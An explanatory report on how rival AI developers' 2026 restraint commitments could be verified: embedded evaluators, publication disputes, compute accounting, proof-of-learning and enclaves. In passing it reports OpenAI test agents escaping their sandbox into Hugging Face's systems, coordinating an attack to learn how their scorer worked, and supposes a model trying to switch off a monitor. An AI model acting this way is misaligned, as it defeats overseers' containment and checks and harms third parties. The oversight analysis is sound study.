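# Verifying commitments among competing AI developers without a neutral enforcer

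## The commitments and the missing enforcer

During 2026, several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems began to promise restraint. Anthropic put off training its next Claude model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training of its strongest models. Six companies signed an accord that calls for outside audits. All of them compete with one another, and no body they all accept can check these promises or punish a company that breaks one.

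Suppose that company A promises to delay its next big training run by six weeks if company B does the same, and B agrees. Each can read the other's announcements and buy its products, but neither can see what is running in the other's data centres. Three weeks in, A hears a rumour that B has started a training run. A has to work out whether the rumour is true, whether the run is the one B promised to delay, and how to respond. If A waits, it may fall behind a competitor that cheated, but if it starts its own run and the rumour was false, A will have broken the agreement itself.

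### What a promise can attach to

A commitment is any stated promise by a developer to do or not do something, whether or not it is legally binding. Most recent commitments cover a single stage of a model's life cycle.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous collection of text, usually over weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Further rounds of training then enable the model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Internal use, or internal deployment, begins when the company's own staff start using the model, and release makes it available to customers.

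A company can keep training a model and using it in-house while holding back its release, and it can keep improving its existing models while delaying pretraining. Internal use has become the more worrying stage because staff now use models to help build the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic let review its internal data and interview its staff, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The extreme form of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human involvement.

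### What companies had promised by December 2026

Researchers were asking how outsiders could check AI developers well before the developers promised to slow down. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, suggested ways to make developers' claims verifiable, including third-party audits, secure hardware and better measurement of computing power. It mostly covers claims developers make about their own systems, for instance that a product is safe or protects privacy.

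Promises to stop came later. An early one, in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued a substantially different version of the policy, which changed that promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main justification was a collective action problem: the level of catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, and a company that slows down alone falls behind.

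A conditional promise looks like the natural answer, and Anthropic seems to have tried one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, describes a slowdown pledge from around June that applied only if every rival did the same. The blogger argued that Anthropic would never have to keep it, since at least one rival would always refuse. The pledge might also never take effect if every rival agreed but Anthropic could not confirm it.

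In July, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for the tools that a slowdown would require, but did not commit anyone to slow down. "Pacing" has since become the usual word for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In September, Anthropic's chief executive adopted the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that pacing means giving companies adequate time to make models safe and having third parties confirm it, not halting training. He committed Anthropic to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, and called this the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. OpenAI then made the same promise.

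The White House accord of 29 September has more signatories than any of these, but it contains nothing about pace. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, in which each company agrees to run internal controls on its models' capabilities and behaviour, empower an internal team to check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The companies will also meet to set standards. President Trump, who also signed, called the accord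 "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In a blog post of 30 November, it said that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI asked all leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to show adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI also committed to publishing its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI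 wants to use it, along with other evaluations, to set the thresholds.

Anthropic's promises of the same day are narrower and easier to pin down:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if its safety and security work has not gone far enough by then.
- It pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model (a model at the leading edge of capability), as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported.
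- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

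The 14 days fall well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer. All four measures are also somewhat tentative. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time", and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore arguably end them early without breaking a promise.

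### Observing, judging and punishing

Discussions of "verifying" a commitment tend to combine three jobs that different people might do. The first is to observe, which means gathering evidence of what the company did. The second is to judge whether that conduct is a breach, an act that breaks the commitment. The third is to punish a breach by making the company worse off for it.

Anthropic's 14-day bar shows that observing conduct, judging it a breach and penalizing it are separate steps. An evaluator inside the company might watch a researcher use a five-day-old model to write software that speeds up all experiments, on both safety and capabilities. Even if the evaluator sees everything, whether this is a breach depends on where the exemption for safety work ends, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws that line for itself. If the evaluator does call it a breach, the bar's public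 terms set no penalty.

| Commitment | Who observes | Who judges | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | The auditor, on whether controls work; the company's own board committee, on whether problems get fixed | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators | The evaluators, who check adherence and report incidents | Nobody |
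| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Not settled; OpenAI will publish its own perplexity figures | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic and, in principle, its embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Nobody |
| Anthropic's 14-day bar | Anthropic and, in principle, its embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Nobody |

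The first column of jobs is the fullest, but even there most of the evidence comes from the company itself. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. This may be an overstatement if the embedded evaluators can read the schedule, but it is true of rivals and the public. OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its internal code, so third parties cannot check them either, and its chief scientist has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

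The means of judging whether companies have kept their commitments are less developed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but asks who would decide what a report must contain and whether it is good enough. In an essay summarised by Common Dreams (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what dangers a model might pose. If they are right, a promise to wait until safeguards are "adequate" is much harder to judge than a promise to wait until a fixed date.

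The closest thing to punishment on the list is the legal risk of making a false statement in a prospectus, and it arose by accident. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and its prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". Because of that risk, Tech Trenches, otherwise scornful of the delay, believes that Anthropic really did postpone something. But securities law protects investors from being misled, and it would not clearly apply to a company that openly changed its mind and started early.

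The commitments lack a neutral enforcer, a body with no stake in the outcome that can both establish a breach and punish it. Companies normally rely on contracts and the courts for this, but Amodei acknowledges that some agreements among rivals to slow down may face legal problems.

### Why the gap matters

The standard model of the situation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players, A and B, each choose whether to keep an agreement or break it (breaking it is called defection) without seeing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

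| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four values have conventional names: the temptation to break a promise that the other side keeps (T = 5), the reward for joint restraint (R = 3), the punishment when both sides break their promises (P = 1) and the "sucker's payoff" for keeping a promise that the other side breaks (S = 0). Only their order matters to the argument. If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking its promise, whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got by keeping their promises.

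If a neutral enforcer catches a breach with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty worth *f*, breaking a promise that B keeps brings A an average of 5 − *pf*. A then does better to keep its own promise once *pf* exceeds 2. If the enforcer catches half of all breaches, the penalty has to be worth more than 4. Without a penalty, *f* is zero, so in a single round A still gets 5 from a breach even if detection is perfect. Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other by withdrawing their own restraint, but that is a different and less certain mechanism.

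This closely matches Anthropic's collective-action argument and OpenAI's complaint about slowing down without knowing what others were doing. The size of the temptation is also plausible. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI each say they have slowed down alone, which a company facing exactly these payoffs would never do. Restraint may benefit a company more than the table shows. Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its shares also rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

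Suppose, then, that joint restraint is worth 5 to each company and cheating only 3, with the other two payoffs as before. A now wants to keep its promise as long as it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above one in three. In that game, the main risk is that a company breaks its promise because it fears the other will, and good observation would mostly remove that fear without any penalty. It is hard to say which game the companies are in, because most of what outsiders know about the cost of slowing down comes from the companies themselves, which have good reason to exaggerate it.

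### Where the views divide

People who want developers to keep these commitments disagree about what should substitute for a neutral enforcer. Amodei and others would start with evaluators inside each company who can see almost everything an employee can. A more technical group would rely on physical and cryptographic evidence, such as records from chips and data centres, because it requires less trust in what anyone says. Others think that only a public authority can judge and punish breaches, and Amodei's proposals for legislation suggest that he partly agrees. Four questions divide them. Can anyone detect a breach soon enough for it to matter? Can the other companies trust a monitor that depends on the company it checks, or on a rival, for money, employment or access? How much must a company reveal to prove that it kept its commitments, when its secrets are what its competitors most want?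 And does detection deter breaches if only the parties themselves can punish them?

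## The case for evaluators inside each company

OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. Testers can learn what a model is able to do, but not when the company began training it or what staff used it for in the two weeks afterwards. Anthropic's latest promises are about those two things. The evidence is in training schedules, usage logs and employees' memories, and a rival won't find it by buying access to the finished model.

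Amodei therefore wants embedded evaluators to do more than test models. They would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models and how the finished models behave. The other two steps of his plan for pacing are coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination between governments. Both need the agreement of people who may refuse, whereas a company can let evaluators in on its own. According to thezvi, Amodei's follow-up essay includes embedded evaluators among its proposed principles for AI legislation, so he doesn't want the arrangement to stay voluntary.

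Supporters also think evaluators learn things from people that they would miss in documents. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator who receives only a company's own report can check its reasoning but may never learn what the company left out. Similarly, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that reviewers can form a clearer picture when they have more access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that outside opinions on safety work will become "increasingly important and valuable".

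### The bank examiner as a model

Amodei and Anthropic cite banking as a precedent. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they affect the public. In the United States, these examiners work for public agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The law entitles them to read a bank's internal records and question its staff. The bank does not choose its examiners or edit their findings, and the agency can order it to fix the problems they find.

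AI evaluators have none of these powers. The company invites them and negotiates what they may see. But they can publish their findings, which bank examiners mostly cannot. Bank supervisors lose little by keeping most findings confidential, because their agency can still act on them. An AI evaluator cannot order a company to do anything, so publication is almost the only way a finding can have consequences outside the company. This is why the hardest negotiations were over who controls the published text.

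### The dispute over publication

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters that this is hard to settle because information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. If AI is speeding up a company's research, for instance, the reasons matter to anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, but they would also help a competitor speed up its own research.

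An OpenAI pilot shows how restrictive such terms can be. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own). According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

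On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The company announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### What the agreements allow

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the agreement as an exchange. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic gives evaluators deep access, and they share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

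Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions. The top tier adds access close to an employee's, and only METR has it. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

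OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo has disclosed the most about its terms, so its agreement is the best one to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
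| Access | Internal systems roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Relevant code, training data, training records and intermediate versions of agreed models |
| What stays closed | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
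| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports with its own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance; METR can publicly dispute them | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

The rules on conversations are the biggest difference. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a model tried to switch off a monitor. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer for contact with Apollo, Apollo must bring the company in before having a substantive conversation. Even if the engineer is approved, Apollo can publish what the engineer said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to Apollo's account, quoted in *OpenAI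 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This gives the public some protection, but it gives very little to an employee who wants to report something discreetly.

The other three projects are also fairly narrow. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are good enough. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), it also plans to study in 2027 how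 OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether to release a model.

Most of this work is about OpenAI's models and safeguards. Only Transluce's 2027 study clearly concerns how OpenAI makes decisions, and none of the projects would check whether the company has really paused a training run.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. In its announcement, the company tied the programme to the White House accord, which is a looser promise than Altman's. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention the September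 pledge, and he worries that OpenAI is retreating from it.

Anthropic has come much closer to its own pledge, but it still keeps its model architecture closed. Neither company has given the full access it promised, thezvi argues, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators and researchers had said what they wanted before either company announced its terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, lists five conditions:

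- Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them share where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter, and can publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
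- The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident of keeping their funding if they reach them.
- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Miles Brundage, who proposed third-party audits in a 2020 paper with colleagues and now runs an institute for AI verification and evaluation. People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed in a personal capacity. The letter is therefore partly a statement of what evaluators hoped to get from the companies, though this doesn't make its conditions unreasonable.

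Anthropic's agreement nearly meets the letter's standard for access. The main shortfall is model architecture, which the exception for other people's data doesn't cover because it belongs to Anthropic. OpenAI does well on variety, with four organisations that have different specialities, but poorly on access. Publication is harder to score because the letter accepts redactions that protect critical intellectual property. A company can redact a great deal and still claim to comply, and only someone who has seen the removed text can judge whether the claim is fair.

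Neither company can fully meet the condition on retaliation while its programme is voluntary, because it could end the arrangement after a critical report. Evaluators funded by donations, as METR is, at least do not risk their income.

The signatories want conditions like these standardised, codified and enforced. They cite AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example, and name work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early cases of its use.

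### What inside access has produced so far

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes the broadest exercise to date. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. They also shared non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast AI was progressing. METR combined this information with its own test results, public sources and the results of an embedded exercise. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

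The report is a useful precedent for checking conduct because it assessed whole companies on a regular schedule, rather than single models before release. But the participants decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and they supplied much of the evidence themselves.

It is also the clearest sign of what Google and Meta have been willing to do. Both signed the White House accord, as did xAI, which was not among the four companies in METR's report. The evaluators' letter cites posts by Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as support for embedding outsiders, but supporting the idea on social media is a much smaller step than agreeing to terms like those METR has at Anthropic.

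In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. METR studied the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. No outsider could have worked this out from Hugging Face's data alone. However, Hugging Face had made the attack public before METR investigated, so the case provides little evidence on whether evaluators would discover a breach that a company was trying to hide.

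METR's work at Anthropic is better evidence on that question. Its staff have been willing to contradict their host. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The August report led to a sharper disagreement. Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had considerably sped up its research, though by less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. From the figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

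In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR used its access to compare the company's public statements with its private ones, found a gap that bears on its safety policy, and published the result, which is close to the job that Amodei has in mind for evaluators.

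The longer study that METR released on the same day, 5 November, shows the limits of the method. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews, according to its own account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR gave the company a full report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed more than half of the evidence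 the evaluators had found most informative.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also says that this study began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it. The October agreement limits redactions to narrow categories, so future reports may be fuller, though perhaps not by much if one of those categories covers how Anthropic trains its models.

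### Can six people cover a laboratory?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six evaluators are too few to examine Anthropic thoroughly. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he welcomes the access but says the comparison with banks is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. Six people designing their own evaluations while trying to keep up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports will leave a lot unread. Krell has seen auditors of large computer systems find real problems in the areas they reached, and he calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

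Evaluators can change how a company behaves without seeing everything. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, yet the chance of an audit discourages some people from cheating. Similarly, an AI company that doesn't know which files METR will open next has a reason to keep all of them in order. This works only if the evaluators choose where to look. METR has more freedom to do so at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI, where Apollo and the company agree in advance on the models, periods and questions. The company must also have something to lose from a bad report, since no penalty follows automatically.

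Coverage matters more for some promises than for others. To hide a pretraining run from six evaluators with access to internal systems, a company would have to keep many people quiet and falsify records that its own staff use every day. But one researcher could break Anthropic's 14-day bar in an afternoon with a few requests to a new model, and the evaluators could easily miss that among everything else the company's staff do with AI.

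### What a rival learns

Embedded evaluators report to the company they work in and to the public. Rivals see only what the public sees, which is a problem if the aim is to reassure them. Anthropic described its redactions in November as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals most need the evidence in order to trust a mutual promise, but they are also the readers Anthropic most wants to keep it from. OpenAI, for example, can read METR's conclusion but has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

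Slow reporting makes this worse. METR's correction of the August risk report came out more than two months after the report itself. At that speed, developers would learn that a rival had broken a six-week delay only after the delay was over.

METR is the closest thing Anthropic and OpenAI have to a shared monitor, because it works inside both companies. METR reports that this year it spent three weeks probing Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and three weeks probing OpenAI's. It knows both companies' practices better than either knows the other's. But it cannot simply tell one company what it learns about the other. Companies already worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, and neither would let METR in if it did so.

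METR could publish a short answer to a question that both companies have agreed on. Suppose it works inside companies A and B from the earlier example. When A hears the rumour that B has started, METR could check B's records and announce whether B has started, without revealing anything about how B trains its models. A would then have to trust METR instead of B.

Under the current agreements, METR may be able to tell OpenAI whether Anthropic has kept its delay, but it could not tell Anthropic whether OpenAI has. At Anthropic, METR has a broad mandate to report on the company's practices, and in its study of research speed it saw figures on training compute, the kind of record that would reveal an early start. At OpenAI, METR's alignment assessment covers a single reinforcement learning run, so it would not cover a new pretraining run elsewhere in the company.

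## The case for physical and cryptographic evidence

A company can keep an evaluator out of a meeting, but training a leading model requires running thousands of chips for weeks or months. Meanwhile, the chips draw electricity, exchange data and hold the partly trained model in memory. Some researchers therefore think that rivals who distrust each other should rely on records and measurements that are very hard to fake, and as little as possible on anyone's word.

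Most researchers working on this kind of evidence have hostile states in mind. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that militaries will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it. The Oxford-led group still thinks states could verify rules on what data centres compute after a few years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are similarly hopeful, but only if engineers first solve a long list of problems. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart have studied how outside measurements could reveal what a chip is doing, while Petrie and Aarne have proposed devices that would sit beside AI chips and guarantee how a company uses them.

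This approach doesn't exclude embedded evaluators. Miles Brundage, who signed the evaluators' open letter, helped write both the Oxford report and the one by Baker and colleagues.

### How to check a claim about training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that much of the later work draws on. Under it, the company being inspected (the host) has to show an inspector what its chips have been doing. Suppose the host is company B, which promised to delay its next big training run by six weeks.

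The inspector begins by counting B's chips, because a secret stock would defeat every later check. Very few factories can make these chips (under two dozen worldwide, according to Shavit in 2023), so governments could follow each one from the factory to its owner and keep a directory of serial numbers. Inspectors would visit a random sample to confirm that B still has the chips and has not tampered with them.

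Next, each chip has to keep a record of its work. Its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy some of the model's weights (its internal numbers). If B could predict these moments, it could load a harmless model just before each copy. B would also keep a training transcript containing the data in the order B used it, the settings of the run and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the whole model).

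These files are some of B's most valuable secrets, so B gives the inspector only a hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but the slightest change produces a completely different one. For example, the widely used formula SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, or work out a large file from its hash. B can therefore hand over the hash on the day without revealing the file, and if B alters the file later, the hash will no longer match. Cryptographers call this "committing" to the data, but this report calls it "sealing" to avoid confusion with the promises companies make.

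Finally, the inspector re-runs a random sample of the work and compares the results. Say that B saved a checkpoint after every *k* updates to the model. The inspector picks a checkpoint W(i), trains from there on the recorded data for *k* updates and gets its own version of the next checkpoint, W′(i+k). The sample passes if

‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

The left-hand side is the distance between B's weights and the inspector's, and ε is a small tolerance. Even an honest host needs it, because tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic make two runs of the same training drift apart. Engineers can remove these differences, but according to *OVIG* (2026), exact replay is hard to use in systems optimised for speed. Jia and colleagues invented this kind of check in 2021 as proof-of-learning, to help people prove that they had trained a model themselves.

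Inspectors can use the copies of weights from the chips to check B's paperwork against its hardware. For every copy they find, B has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. If B had secretly started pretraining, some of its chips would have held weights that no permitted transcript leads to.

B could try to forge one. Researchers have already fooled the original proof-of-learning check, and Shavit's inspector faces a tougher opponent than that check was designed for, because B knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. One defence is to make B start every run from weights generated by a public formula, so that it can't pass off one long run as several short ones. Another is to make B seal its data and settings before training starts, when it can't know which weights its chips will hold when each copy is made.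 This is harder with reinforcement learning, because much of the data comes from the model's own attempts during the run. Nobody has yet proved that any version of the check is secure against a developer in B's position, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of these methods, still classes it as needing research and development.

Even a flawless transcript covers only the run it describes, and B promised not to start another. Checking that promise requires compute accounting, which means adding up all the work B's chips could have done and confirming that its declared work and idle time account for nearly all of it. With 100,000 chips, B has 4.2 million chip-days over six weeks. If its declared work and idle time come to 3.9 million, B has to explain a gap equal to about 7,100 chips running for the whole period.

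B could close the gap on paper by exaggerating how much computing its customers needed. Baker and colleagues would look for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, or chips that use more power than the work should require. They would also compare the detailed pattern of each chip's power use with the expected pattern. These checks all rely on estimates, so B could hide a small enough run within the margin of error. With a margin of 5%, that could be the work of 5,000 of its 100,000 chips.

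### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into checking four claims: the host did the work it declared, that work followed the rules, its known data centres did nothing else, and it has no secret ones. A host that wants to cheat will do so where the inspector's checks are weakest, so extra certainty about the other three claims does little good. They describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

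| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records the chip itself makes of what it ran | The most direct view of the computation | Depends on the chip's maker; flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
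| Analog sensors, plus re-running of samples | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Imprecise; the re-running needs computers both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report a breach | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Simple, with many precedents | Some people lie well |
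| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted messages | Doesn't need the host's cooperation | Other parties cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology, and METR's interviews at Anthropic already resemble one of them. These layers work better when more people would have to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, but future projects could need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff too unreliable to support an agreement by itself but useful alongside technical checks.

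Counting six separate layers overstates how independent the technical ones are. Network taps and power sensors measure different things, but both need devices that neither side can secretly alter and trusted computers to analyse their data. A flaw in those computers could weaken both layers at once.

### Programs that read secrets and report a verdict

An inspector who re-runs part of B's training would normally see the data and the weights, which B is unlikely to allow. A secure enclave offers a way round this. It is a protected part of a processor that runs a program its owner cannot read or alter, and it can prove which program ran. The two sides could use one as follows:

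1. B and the inspector read the code of a test program and agree on it.
2. B loads the program into the enclave. The processor computes the program's hash and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the hash belongs to the program they agreed on.
4. B encrypts its training records so that only this program can open them. The inspector can add secret tests in the same way, so that B can't prepare for them.
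5. The program compares the records with the hashes B handed over earlier, runs the tests and releases a signed verdict, such as "pass" or "fail".

The inspector learns very little beyond the verdict, as long as the program's output is strictly limited. The technology is already good enough for small trials. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK government's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations.

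An enclave cannot prove that the records it reads are true. If B gives it a good enough forgery, the program will run as agreed and return the wrong verdict, so B would still need to keep records on the chips and seal them as it worked.

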